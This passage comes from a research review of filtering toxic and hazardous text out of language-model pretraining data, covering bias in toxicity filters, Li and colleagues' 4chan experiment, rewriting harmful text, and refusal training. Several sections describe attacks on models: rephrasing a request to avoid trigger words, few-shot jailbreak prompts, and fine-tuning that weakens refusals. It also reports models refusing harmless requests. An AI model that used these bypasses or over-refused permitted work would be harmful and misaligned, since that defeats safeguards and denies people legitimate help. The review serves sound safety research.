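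A capable model might also reconstruct the missing knowledge by reasoning. Someone could avoid the word "bomb" and ask for a compact device that releases a lot of energy in under a second. A model trained on physics and chemistry might work out an answer even if its developer had removed every page about explosives. People first discovered these technologies without instructions, so a sufficiently capable model could in principle do the same. Preventing this by filtering would mean removing the general science or weakening the model's reasoning, and either would take away a great deal of harmless capability.

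How far this is possible probably depends on the subject. A model can deduce a good deal about explosives from general chemistry. Software is even easier to explore, because an agent can run an attempted exploit, see the result and try again within seconds, so one would expect a small reduction like Moonshot's. Biology is harder, because a model may have no way to find a missing fact about a particular virus without a laboratory, though better reasoning could help it narrow down the possibilities.

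Published experiments so far give little evidence that larger models use reasoning to reconstruct filtered knowledge of biology or medicine. Maiwald and colleagues found that filtered protein models fell further behind unfiltered ones on viral proteins as model size increased, and Rathi and Radford found that the slowdown on medical text also grew with model size. If larger models were reconstructing the missing knowledge, these differences should have shrunk. But all the models were small by commercial standards, and the researchers tested them on prediction, exam questions and short answers, which give a model little opportunity to reason at length.

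A better test would give filtered and unfiltered models of several sizes the same multi-step problems, described by function instead of by name, with no search tool. If the gap between filtered and unfiltered models narrowed as the models grew, that would be good evidence that larger models reconstruct what was filtered out. Repeating the test with a search tool would show how much search helps.

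### Why the accounts can differ

The three best-known accounts concern different models, different data and different aims.

| | O'Brien and colleagues | Wei, on Anthropic's work | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 6.9 billion parameters | Not given | Nearly 3 trillion parameters |
| Removed material | Text related to biological weapons | Weapons text, then broader science | Security text and tasks |
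| Stage of removal | All of pretraining | Pretraining | Mid-training and reinforcement learning |
| Test of harmful ability | Mostly multiple-choice questions | Not given | Working exploits |
| Aim | Keep hazardous knowledge out of a model anyone can modify | High assurance against misuse | Avoid extending what open models can do |

The results in the table are compatible, because a filter could leave a 6.9-billion-parameter model close to guessing on biology questions and a much larger model still able to give dangerous help. The larger model learns more from each page the filter misses, knows more general science, and may be able to search for information it lacks. O'Brien and colleagues counted the drop relative to an unfiltered model as a success, while Anthropic needed confidence that the remaining ability was low enough.

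The value of filtering also depends on time, because filtered models keep improving with scale. If each new generation of models has ten times the effective compute of the last, a 30-fold setback like the one from Rathi and Radford's document filter lasts less than two generations. The setback grew with model size in their experiments, so the delay could be longer. An open-weight developer might value the delay because it gives others time to prepare defences, but a company that has to keep its model below a fixed limit would need another safeguard by the time the delay ended.

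## Removing toxic text, and the case for keeping some

Developers were filtering toxic language out of training data well before they worried about weapons text, so researchers have had longer to measure the side effects. In these studies, "toxic" usually means flagged by the Perspective API, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that estimates how likely readers are to find a comment rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion. Filters based on these scores make models less abusive, but they also remove ordinary text by and about minorities and make models worse at recognising abuse. There is also some evidence that a model trained on toxic text is easier to detoxify afterwards.

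### Whose text a word list removes

C4 is a public corpus made from an April 2019 snapshot of the web, and Google trained its T5 models on it. Its makers deleted every page that contained any word on a list of obscene and offensive terms. The list was first used to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt C4 without this filter to find out what the filter had removed.

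The word list removed 30 million of 395 million pages. These made up 8% of the pages but 21% of the tokens, because they were about three times as long as the rest. A long page has more chances to contain a listed word, whatever its subject. Dodge and colleagues grouped a sample of 100,000 removed pages by topic, and only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups were about science, medicine, law and politics. The list was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation. In a small sample of removed pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

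The researchers also sorted pages by dialect, using a model based on tweets. The word list removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6% of those in White-aligned English. African American English made up 0.07% of the pages that remained. These percentages imply that its share was about 0.11% before the word list was applied, so the list reduced an already small share but did not cause most of the shortage.

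A classifier takes context into account, so it should do better than a list, but it reproduces the mistakes of the people who labelled its examples. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, point to two sources of error. Annotators who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse. Much real abuse is also aimed at minorities, so a classifier learns to treat the names of these groups as a sign of abuse.

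Xu and colleagues compared four ways of detoxifying GPT-2 after pretraining. One of them uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal activations as it generates text. This method multiplied the model's perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mention a minority. Detoxifying a model after pretraining can therefore do the same kind of damage as filtering its pretraining data if the toxicity labels are biased.

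### Training on the cleaner text

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) measured how a toxicity filter affects a model trained from scratch. They trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4 and on three versions of it filtered with Perspective API. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so filtering reduced the variety of the text but not the amount of training. The table gives the share of harmless prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic, and the prediction loss on C4 pages with the lowest and highest toxicity scores.

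| Pages removed | Pages kept | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Loss, least toxic pages | Loss, most toxic pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 44% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| Score above 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| Score above 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| Score above 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

The mildest filter harmed the model mostly on toxic pages, as the researchers intended. But even the rise of 0.03 on the least toxic pages would take about 30% more compute to offset, under the assumptions used earlier. The strictest filter left the model about as good at predicting text as an unfiltered model a third of its size, and lowered its accuracy on the LAMBADA reading test from 50% to 35%.

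Filtering also worsened predictions unevenly across social groups. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and actors equally well, but filtering raised the loss more for actresses. It also raised the loss more for text about ethnic minorities than for text about European Americans, and more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in White-aligned English. The loss was already much higher for African American English tweets (5.53 against 4.77) when C4's own word list was the only filter.

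Prediction loss can badly understate this kind of harm. Welbl and colleagues prove this for a filter on a model's output. If the filter lets through at least a share ε of what the model writes, the per-token loss on a text of n tokens rises by at most −ln(ε)/n. If a filter blocks 99 out of every 100 texts about actresses, for example, the loss on a 100-token text rises by at most 4.6/100, or 0.046, even though the system has almost stopped writing about actresses. A small gap in loss between two groups is therefore poor evidence that a filter treats them alike. The proof doesn't cover filters on training data, but the researchers think similar concerns apply.

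Toxicity scores can overstate how toxic a detoxified model is. Perspective API still scored some continuations as very toxic after strong detoxification, but human raters judged most of them harmless. The word "gay" appeared in 30% of the most strongly detoxified model's continuations that scored above 0.5. Filtering harder to lower the score further might remove more text about gay people without making the model less abusive.

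Checking the output worked better than filtering the data. When a separate classifier rejected toxic drafts from the unfiltered model, the share of harmless prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 44% to 5%, compared with 17% for the strictest data filter. Only a developer who controls how people run the model can do this, and the output classifier can have the same biases as the data filter.

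### Question answering and the recognition of abuse

Two years later, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, examined what else models lose when toxic text is filtered from their training data. They trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on differently selected versions of C4 and the Pile, another public corpus. Their version of C4 included the pages that the word list would have removed. The table shows how filtering C4 with Perspective API changed average performance on a large collection of question-answering tests.

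| Pages removed | Text kept | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| The least toxic pages | 92% | +1.7% |

Each row comes from one model, so a change of half a percent means little. The steady decline from row to row is more convincing. Longpre and colleagues did not replace the removed text, and they acknowledge that this may explain the decline. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because a quality filter that removed 27% of the same corpus improved question answering by 1.2%, while a toxicity filter that removed 24% lowered it by 2.0%.

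Part of the reason may be that toxic pages are often well written. In both corpora, pages with high toxicity scores had higher quality scores than pages with low toxicity scores and were at least 2.5 times as long. In the Pile, books had the most profanity and sexual content but also high quality scores. A novel whose characters swear at each other can teach a model a lot about how people talk and what they know.

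The same filters made models worse at identifying toxic language, even after Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned every model on labelled examples of abuse. The models trained on the most heavily filtered text generated the least toxic language and were the worst at recognising it. The model trained without the least toxic pages did best on every test of recognition. Welbl and colleagues had found a similar effect with a simpler method. They trained a small toxicity classifier on a model's internal activity, and its F1 score was 0.78 for the unfiltered model and 0.73 for the most heavily filtered one.

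As with the medical filters, a cut-off from one project is a poor guide for another. Removing pages with toxicity scores above 0.5 took out 24% of Longpre and colleagues' version of C4, but Welbl and colleagues found that only 0.6% of C4 pages scored 0.5 or higher. Part of the difference is probably due to the pages that Longpre and colleagues had put back.

### Newer filters still disagree

Some developers took these losses seriously. Meta chose not to filter unsafe text comprehensively when it trained Llama 2, according to *Towards Safer Generative Language Models* (2023), a survey of safety methods. Others still filter such text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says its developers removed "not safe for work" text from the pretraining corpus, but does not report how much the model lost as a result.

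Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, reviewed 55 technical reports and found that descriptions of such filters had become vaguer over time. They then ran seven filters on samples of the web from August 2024 and counted how many mentions of named people each one removed. The table leaves out a second word list, which removed less than 1% of the mentions of any group. The paper uses "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and for some minorities in Western countries.

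| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list from Shutterstock | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Perspective API, above 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
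| Similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The word list and two of the classifiers removed mentions of women roughly two to four times as often as mentions of men, partly because they target sexual content. "Pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the toxicity filters removed, though it was not among the most common in the whole sample. Perspective API removed mentions of the groups at almost equal rates, but it removed very few at that threshold.

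The filters also flagged different sentences as toxic. Profanity-check flagged only 36% of those that FastText flagged. Quality filters, which keep pages that resemble a trusted source, can't replace toxicity filters, since the one based on Wikipedia kept about nine in ten of the sentences that other filters had flagged as harmful. Stranisci and Hardmeier measured how filtering changes the text, but they didn't train models to test how it would affect them.

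### Crowded directions

If filtering makes a model worse at recognising abuse, it might also make abuse harder to control. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that it does in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, starting from how a model stores concepts.

At each step, a language model represents text as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions. Many concepts, or "features", seem to correspond to directions in this space. Moving the point in one direction might make the text more formal, and moving it in another might make it more French. A model has to represent far more features than it has dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles to one another. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model represents these features using directions that partly overlap. If the direction for toxicity overlaps heavily with the one for talk about religion,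 for example, then pushing the model away from toxicity also pushes it away from talk about religion.

Li and colleagues measure this overlap as entanglement. Let vᵢ be the direction of feature i, scaled to length 1. Its entanglement is the largest overlap with any other feature:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j other than i

The dot product of two such directions is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they point the same way. The measure takes the absolute value because features that point in exactly opposite directions are as hard to change separately as features that point the same way.

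With N features in M dimensions, some overlap is unavoidable. A result known as the Welch bound says that the largest entanglement is at least

√((N − M) / ((N − 1) × M))

For three directions in a plane, this gives 0.5, and spacing them 60 degrees apart achieves it exactly. For the 12 features and four dimensions in Li and colleagues' toy experiment, it gives √(8/44), or 0.43. Their model could not quite reach 0.43 because the true minimum for more than ten directions in four dimensions is 0.5, but the difference hardly matters here.

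The toy experiment used three generators that each cycled through the same four symbols in a different order. This produced 12 distinct sequences, which the researchers treated as the features. They trained models with only four dimensions on mixtures of these sequences, varying the share that came from one generator and using ten random seeds for each mixture. When that generator supplied little data, its features were more entangled than the others. As its share grew, their entanglement dropped sharply towards the average of the other features, which was about 0.8.

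The rare features only caught up with the common ones, and even the common ones stayed far above the minimum, so these models did not pack their directions efficiently. The experiment supports the modest claim that a feature rare in the training data ends up more crowded by others. Li and colleagues suggest that toxicity is such a feature in a model trained on clean text, and that adding toxic text would give it a more separate direction.

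### Adding 4chan to clean text

To test this on real language, Li and colleagues trained models with the same design as Olmo-1B, an open model of about 1 billion parameters. They used C4 as the clean text and posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board as the toxic text. They kept the amount of C4 fixed and raised the share of 4chan from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mixture, with different random seeds.

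More 4chan text made the models steadily better at classifying statements as toxic or not. To test whether the models also represented toxicity more clearly internally, the researchers trained a probe on each attention head, a component that carries information from earlier words to later ones. A probe is a linear classifier, used here to predict from a head's activity whether the text is toxic. Average accuracy was about 0.9 points higher in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the clean one (95% interval 0.67 to 1.18). This average gain was small, but more heads reached a high accuracy, and steering relies on the most accurate heads.

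Inference-time intervention (ITI) steers a model as it writes by shifting the activity of selected attention heads along the direction that separates toxic from harmless text, towards the harmless side. Li and colleagues steered 30 heads at three strengths. They also tried a simple prompt asking for respectful and unbiased text. The models continued 3,000 prompts from each of two test sets: ToxiGen, which is about demographic groups, and Real Toxicity Prompts, which contains opening lines that tend to draw out abuse. Perspective API scored the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100.

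| Training text | Treatment | ToxiGen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| | Prompt | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| | Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| | Prompt | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
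| | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| | Strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Before steering, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model, but it was less toxic at every steering strength. Toxicity after steering was lowest when 4chan made up 10% of the training data. It rose at higher percentages but stayed below the clean model's.

Training on 4chan text reduced general ability only slightly, with an average score over eight benchmarks of 51% when 4chan made up 10% of the data and 52% without it. Steering did more harm, since even weak steering raised the 10% model's prediction loss from 2.62 to 2.65, and strong steering raised it to 3.23, a severe loss of fluency.

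### Comparing models at the same cost

Strong steering raised the loss by 0.28 in the clean model and by 0.61 in the 4chan model, so it is fairer to compare them at about the same loss. Medium steering of the 4chan model gives a loss of 2.85, and strong steering of the clean model gives 2.88. At these settings, the 4chan model is far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.3 against 13.3).

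ToxiGen probably favours steering, because Li and colleagues trained their probes on ToxiGen text and seem to have steered along the same directions. On Real Toxicity Prompts, a more independent test, toxic training data has an advantage when steering is weak, but not when it is strong. With weak steering, the 4chan model scored 20.1 at a loss of 2.65, compared with about 24 for the clean model at the same loss, estimated by interpolation.

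Developers are more likely to use fine-tuning than steering. Li and colleagues tried both supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on sample answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it on pairs of answers to prefer the better one.

| Share of 4chan | Fine-tuning, ToxiGen | Fine-tuning, Real Toxicity | DPO, ToxiGen | DPO, Real Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 28.0 | 38.9 | 29.7 |
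| 5% | 38.4 | 26.2 | 33.9 | 19.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 25.8 | 27.5 | 13.0 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 25.8 | 26.9 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 26.4 | 29.3 | 16.0 |

Toxic data barely changed the results of supervised fine-tuning but greatly improved those of DPO. On Real Toxicity Prompts, DPO lowered the clean model's score only from 31.2 to 29.7, but lowered the 10% model's score from 46.1 to 13.0. The two models had almost the same prediction loss after DPO (2.71 and 2.73). This is better evidence for the paper's claim than the steering results, because it compares models with similar prediction loss and does not depend on ToxiGen probes. However, the effect is surprisingly large, and one would want to see it repeated before relying on it.

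Li and colleagues also report that their method beats fine-tuning, because the 10% model with weak steering was less toxic and had a lower loss than the clean model after either kind of fine-tuning. That comparison changes both the training data and the treatment, so a developer deciding whether to filter should instead compare models that received the same treatment.

The results on jailbreaks are weaker. With strong steering applied to both models, an automated attack succeeded on 46% of 200 harmful requests against the clean model and 38.5% against the 10% model. The standard error of that difference is about 5 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Strong steering also impaired the 10% model much more, which may have left it less able to give a harmful answer.

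### Is it the toxicity that helps?

The models with more 4chan data also trained on more text in total, about 11% more at the 10% mixture and 28% more at the largest. To check whether this affected general ability, Li and colleagues compared versions trained on the same number of tokens. MMLU accuracy rose from 31.2% without 4chan to 32.8% at 20%, then fell to 31.4% at 25%. These scores are only 6 to 8 points above chance. They are higher than the 25.9% that Madaan and colleagues' much larger models reached in the ordinary format, so Li and colleagues probably used an easier one, such as cloze scoring. The 1.6-point gain is about what luck would produce when picking the best of several mixtures. The result shows that moderate amounts of 4chan do no great harm to general ability, but it doesn't show that they improve it.

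Li and colleagues don't report a matching check for toxicity. A useful control would add the same amount of text from an ordinary forum. 4chan posts are shorter, more informal and more conversational than C4 text, as well as more abusive, and any of these differences could help a model respond to a prompt or to preference training. If polite forum posts brought the same benefit, developers could get it without training on abusive text.

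4chan is also an extreme source. Its abuse has a recognisable style, which should make it easier for a model to learn a separate direction for it. On the ordinary web, toxic passages are scattered through novels, news reports and arguments, and they may not form such a distinct category. The clean text was also unusually clean, because C4's makers had already applied their word list. Li and colleagues therefore tested adding concentrated abuse to it, whereas a developer with a filter usually has to decide whether to delete the small amount of toxic text already in the corpus. In the corpus behind GPT-2, for example, 4.3% of documents had a toxicity score of at least 0.5.

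The best share may not carry over to larger models either. At 10%, Li and colleagues' models trained on about 2.2 billion tokens of 4chan text. A commercial corpus of 10 trillion tokens that is 0.1% toxic after filtering would contain 10 billion toxic tokens, more than four times as many. If the amount of toxic text matters rather than its share, a model trained on that corpus might have a clear concept of toxicity despite the filter. The experiment can't show which matters, and Li and colleagues say that developers should find the right proportion by testing.

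Better steering could also make the question less important. *GAPS* (2026) compares ordinary steering with methods that apply it only where needed. At the same level of toxicity, the selective methods kept perplexity lower, and on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model the paper's new method preserved substantially more MMLU accuracy. On a smaller Qwen 3 model, all the methods scored about the same on MMLU. Some of the performance lost when steering a model trained on clean text may therefore come from the steering method rather than the missing data.

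No independent replication of Li and colleagues' result seems to have appeared by late 2026. The closest comparison is with image generators. *No Safe Dose* (2026) compares models trained with different shares of unsafe images and then fine-tuned identically on safe ones. Fine-tuning made every model produce more unsafe images, whatever its training data, which undid some of the safety gained by filtering. Models trained only on images that a classifier had rated safe still produced unsafe ones about 15 to 17% of the time, apparently by combining harmless elements. This fits the idea that filtering works poorly against behaviour a model can assemble from ordinary parts. But the fine-tuning was not meant to suppress unsafe images, so it doesn't test whether training on unsafe data makes suppression easier.

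Li and colleagues' evidence is good enough to justify testing a less strict filter together with the planned post-training. They say they definitively answer whether developers should filter toxic data, but their evidence comes from small models and one toxic source. It also concerns a way of speaking, so it may not apply to hazardous knowledge.

### Testing the explanation

The mechanism Li and colleagues propose doesn't depend on neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts, although they cite such neurons as a sign of superposition. Their measure is based on the angles between directions in the space that a model's layers use to pass information between them. A model has many more neurons than that space has dimensions, so the directions the neurons write to would have to overlap even if each neuron responded to only one concept.

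However, Li and colleagues did not measure entanglement in the 1-billion-parameter models. Higher probe accuracy shows that toxicity is easier to detect in the model's activity, but a concept can become easier to detect and still overlap with others. A direct test of the explanation would measure the angles between the toxicity direction and those for, say, religion, sexuality and informal speech, in models trained with and without 4chan. The effect on DPO could be real even if the explanation is wrong.

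### Rewriting instead of deleting

A developer can also reword a toxic passage while keeping its content. A rude post about a tax reform may contain a sound point that deletion would lose.

*Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, ACL 2026) presents a method for rewriting toxic text. The researchers prompt a language model to rewrite a toxic sentence, while a smaller model trained on hate speech also predicts each next word. When the smaller model gives a word a much higher probability than the main model does, the program makes that word less likely to be chosen. The program generates several versions and keeps the one with the best combined score for low toxicity and similarity in meaning to the original.

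The researchers rewrote a hate-speech dataset in this way and fine-tuned four existing models on the result. The table shows the models' MMLU accuracy and the probability that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic, for the kinds of hate speech covered in training.

| Model | Toxic before | Toxic after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.54 | 0.18 | 31.8% | 30.8% |
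| Llama 2 7B | 0.59 | 0.16 | 40.9% | 38.6% |
| OPT 6.7B | 0.79 | 0.16 | 34.1% | 32.8% |
| Falcon 7B | 0.59 | 0.13 | 39.3% | 35.1% |

Toxicity fell sharply in all four models. Three of them also lost about 14% of their MMLU score above the 25% expected from guessing, and Falcon lost 29%, though Shao and colleagues call the effect negligible. The models' output also became less varied. For Llama 2, the share of distinct word pairs fell by half, and perplexity rose from 7.5 to 18.4. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that strong detoxification can make text formulaic and weaken sarcasm and emotional force.

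When the researchers used the instructions alone, without the second model and the final selection, GPT-2 XL's toxicity fell only from 0.54 to 0.48. Most of the full method's improvement came from suppressing particular words as the program rewrote the text.

This experiment doesn't show that rewriting toxic text works better than deleting it. All four models had already been pretrained on data that included toxic text, and the researchers did not compare rewriting with removing the same sentences. They also did not test whether the models could still recognise abuse, an ability that Longpre and colleagues found filters to damage. Rewriting removes the abusive wording just as deletion does, so it may do little to protect that ability. It is probably better than deletion at preserving facts and topics, including discussion of minorities.

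In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite harmful web pages as lessons, conversations and other formats that explain why the subject is sensitive, which produced 100 billion tokens for pretraining. They combined this with filtering, sample refusals and moral lessons to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Together, these measures cut the success rate of harmful requests from 38.8% to 8.4% with no loss on standard benchmarks, though the model refused somewhat more harmless requests. These results don't show how much the rewriting contributed.

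One of their examples also shows how rewriting can lose facts. The original page describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, with two victims still hanging and a third on the ground. The rewritten version is a conversation between a child and a parent. Maini and colleagues print only its opening, which omits the place and year and describes people hanging from trees, though the original caption mentions no trees. A developer who rewrites billions of tokens would need to check samples for such errors, because the model will learn them as facts.

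A less drastic option is to label harmful text instead of removing it. Maini and colleagues also left some harmful passages in the corpus, added a marker flagging them as potentially unsafe, and then, when generating text, chose continuations in which the marker was unlikely to appear. The model can learn to recognise such text without treating it as an example to follow. Li and colleagues tested two older labelling methods on their own models. The method that did better on ToxiGen lowered toxicity on that benchmark from 41.4 to 19.0 but barely changed the score on Real Toxicity Prompts, at a loss of 2.73.

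Whichever method a developer chooses, it probably works best when used from the start. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) varied when safety data, including rewritten text, was added to the training run. After fine-tuning on mathematics, models using ordinary text generation resisted harmful requests better if the safety data had been added at the beginning of pretraining or a fifth of the way through.

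## Teaching a model to refuse on a subject it never learned

Removing toxic text makes a model worse at recognising abuse, and removing hazardous science might make it worse at recognising the questions it should refuse. Experiments so far suggest that a model can learn to refuse a whole subject that was missing from its pretraining data. It is much less clear whether the model can refuse the dangerous questions in that subject and still answer the harmless ones.

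### Refusing health questions

Rathi and Radford trained their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse medical questions. The training examples paired common health questions with one-sentence refusals and general requests with normal answers. They then gave the models new questions of both kinds and had Claude Sonnet 4 identify the refusals.

The model trained on text with medical words replaced by placeholders refused about twice as many health questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more general requests. The model trained with loss masking, which leaves the medical words visible as context, refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The model trained without medical documents did worst at telling health questions from general requests, refusing the general ones almost as often.

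Part of that failure came from the form of the refusal. In a second version of the experiment, the models learned to produce a single refusal symbol instead of a sentence. The document-filtered model then refused few general requests, though it still did slightly worse than the unfiltered model on health questions.

The token-filtered model refused twice as often as the unfiltered model, so the unfiltered model can have refused at most about half of the health questions. That is a poor result for a model that knows medicine, and better refusal training might have closed the gap. Rathi and Radford repeated the refusal training with three seeds but seem to have pretrained only one model of each kind. The experiment is good evidence that refusal training still works after token filtering, but weaker evidence that filtering makes it work better.

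The experiment also didn't separately test the hardest questions, which are harmless ones close to medicine. A model that refused ordinary biology questions along with medical ones could therefore still have scored well.

Refusals matter for a filtered model partly because its answers can be very bad, and a refusal would at least lead the person to look elsewhere. For example, when asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the document-filtered model answered that a cold typically occurs when the temperature is below 40°F, and Covid when it is below 70°F.

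### Unfamiliar words and familiar ones

Rathi and Radford think their task differs from the one in the toxicity studies, which would explain why the results seem to contradict each other. A model trained without medical text only has to detect unfamiliar words in a question, whereas a model trained without abusive text has usually seen every word in an abusive message in other contexts. "Go back where you came from" could be advice to a lost driver or abuse aimed at an immigrant, and no single word shows which. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a related point about filters, that whether a piece of data is harmful depends on its context.

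To test this account, Rathi and Radford trained probes on the models' internal activity. The first set distinguished medical words from other words. Filtered models were only marginally worse at this than unfiltered ones, and the gap closed as the models grew. The second set distinguished text about neurology from text about infectious disease, and here the token-filtered models were much worse than both the unfiltered and the document-filtered ones. This would be expected if the token-filtered models mainly detect unfamiliarity, because the two fields are equally unfamiliar to them.

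The second test used models with 61 million parameters, the smallest in the study's main experiments. The gap on the first task closed as the models got larger, so the gap between medical fields might close too.

The account may also explain why the filtering methods gave such different refusal rates. With placeholders, medical words hardly ever appear in the pretraining text, so they stand out in a health question. With loss masking, they still appear as context, so they stand out less. Document filtering leaves medical words scattered through pages on other subjects, so the model doesn't learn medicine well but also lacks a clear signal that the subject is new. This would fit the document-filtered model's poor result, but Rathi and Radford did not test it.

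If a model refuses because a subject is unfamiliar, the developer has only coarse control over what it refuses. Suppose a filter removes text about nerve agents and pesticides. The developer may be able to train the model to refuse both subjects, but may struggle to make it refuse one and discuss the other. The model might also refuse harmless subjects that are rare in its training data, such as an obscure programming language.

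The refusals could also disappear when someone adds the missing knowledge. Rathi and Radford suggest that filtering and refusal training can reinforce each other, but if an attacker fine-tunes the model on medical papers, medical words become familiar, which might weaken the refusals while the model learns the subject. A developer could check this by fine-tuning a filtered model on the removed text and measuring both its refusals and its knowledge.

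A filtered model's refusal may be more like admitting ignorance than declining a dangerous request. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) suggests that the order in which a developer teaches these two kinds of refusal matters. Models lost much of their general ability when they learned to refuse unsafe requests before questions they could not answer, but kept it when they learned in the reverse order. The paper did not test filtered models, but a developer who plans to teach both kinds of refusal could try starting with questions the model cannot answer.

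### Training only on the safest text

Most of the evidence that filtering weakens refusals comes from work by Maini and colleagues. They rated web text for safety risk from 0 to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different mixtures. They then gave each model much the same post-training, including examples of refusals. At that point, harmful requests almost always failed on every model. Differences appeared only after the researchers fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, which weakened the refusals as a side effect.

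| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded after the mathematics |
|---|---|
| All the original text | 38.8% |
| Only text rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Text rated 0, plus rewritten versions of text rated 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues based on text rated 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, plus markers on harmful text | About 8% |

Only the first two rows isolate the effect of filtering, and they differ by 5 points. The test would need about 740 independent harmful requests for that difference to be statistically significant, even ignoring random variation between training runs. The filter was also broad enough to remove text with even a mild rating, so the model lost a good deal of ordinary writing about sensitive subjects as well as abuse.

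The later rows show that adding the right material helps much more than filtering hurts. Much of that material directly demonstrates refusing or explains why something is wrong, so the results don't show that the model needs to read harmful text. The paper credits the moral lessons with the largest gain, but by its own figures they lowered the success rate by 5.1 points, less than the refusal dialogues (8.5) or the rewritten text (10.2).

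When the researchers introduced the markers only in post-training, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded after the model was trained on mathematics, nearly four times as many as when the markers were in the pretraining data. A model may need to be trained on labelled examples of harmful text early for the labels to still work after later training.

Maini and colleagues are inconsistent about whether their methods made the models too cautious. They mention a modest increase in refusals of harmless requests in their introduction, but they found no such increase when they tested the models on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects.

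The follow-up study, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, also found that training only on safe text produced the least safe models before post-training. Again, these models had seen neither the refusal examples nor the harmful text. They may also have learned fewer facts. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the safe-only model scored 6.0%, while a model that received the rewritten text and other safety data from the start scored 12.7%. The two models' averages over seven benchmarks differed by only about one point.

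### Attacks on the filtered model

O'Brien and colleagues tested attacks on two post-trained models from Maini and colleagues, one pretrained on unfiltered text and the other on text filtered for toxic and other harmful content. The attacks included few-shot prompts, which show the model several examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests before a new request, and fine-tuning on 3,900 harmful examples. GPT-4o graded the answers to 250 harmful requests for willingness and accuracy.

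The filtered model resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than the unfiltered one and was substantially more vulnerable to few-shot prompts. The two had similar general ability, so that does not explain the difference. O'Brien and colleagues warn that these models are small and larger ones may behave differently.

These results fit the distinction between knowledge and propensities. To comply with a harmful request, a model only has to answer what it is asked, which every assistant learns to do. A few examples in a prompt are enough to bring that behavior back, but not to teach a model virology.

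According to Rathi and Radford's account, a model that never learned a body of facts can also notice that the subject is new. But a model trained without abusive text can still produce abuse, and it has fewer examples to teach it when ordinary language is harmful.

Later training can make up for some of the missing examples. O'Brien and colleagues also applied circuit breaking to the models. This post-training method disrupts the internal processing of harmful requests. It worked on the filtered model too, after training on harmful requests paired with harmful and harmless answers. So developers who filter pretraining data can still use some harmful text later to teach the model what to avoid.

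### Marking sentences instead of deleting them

A developer who wants finer control could keep the hazardous text and teach the model to treat it differently. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, call their version Token Inoculation. They train a finished assistant in two steps.

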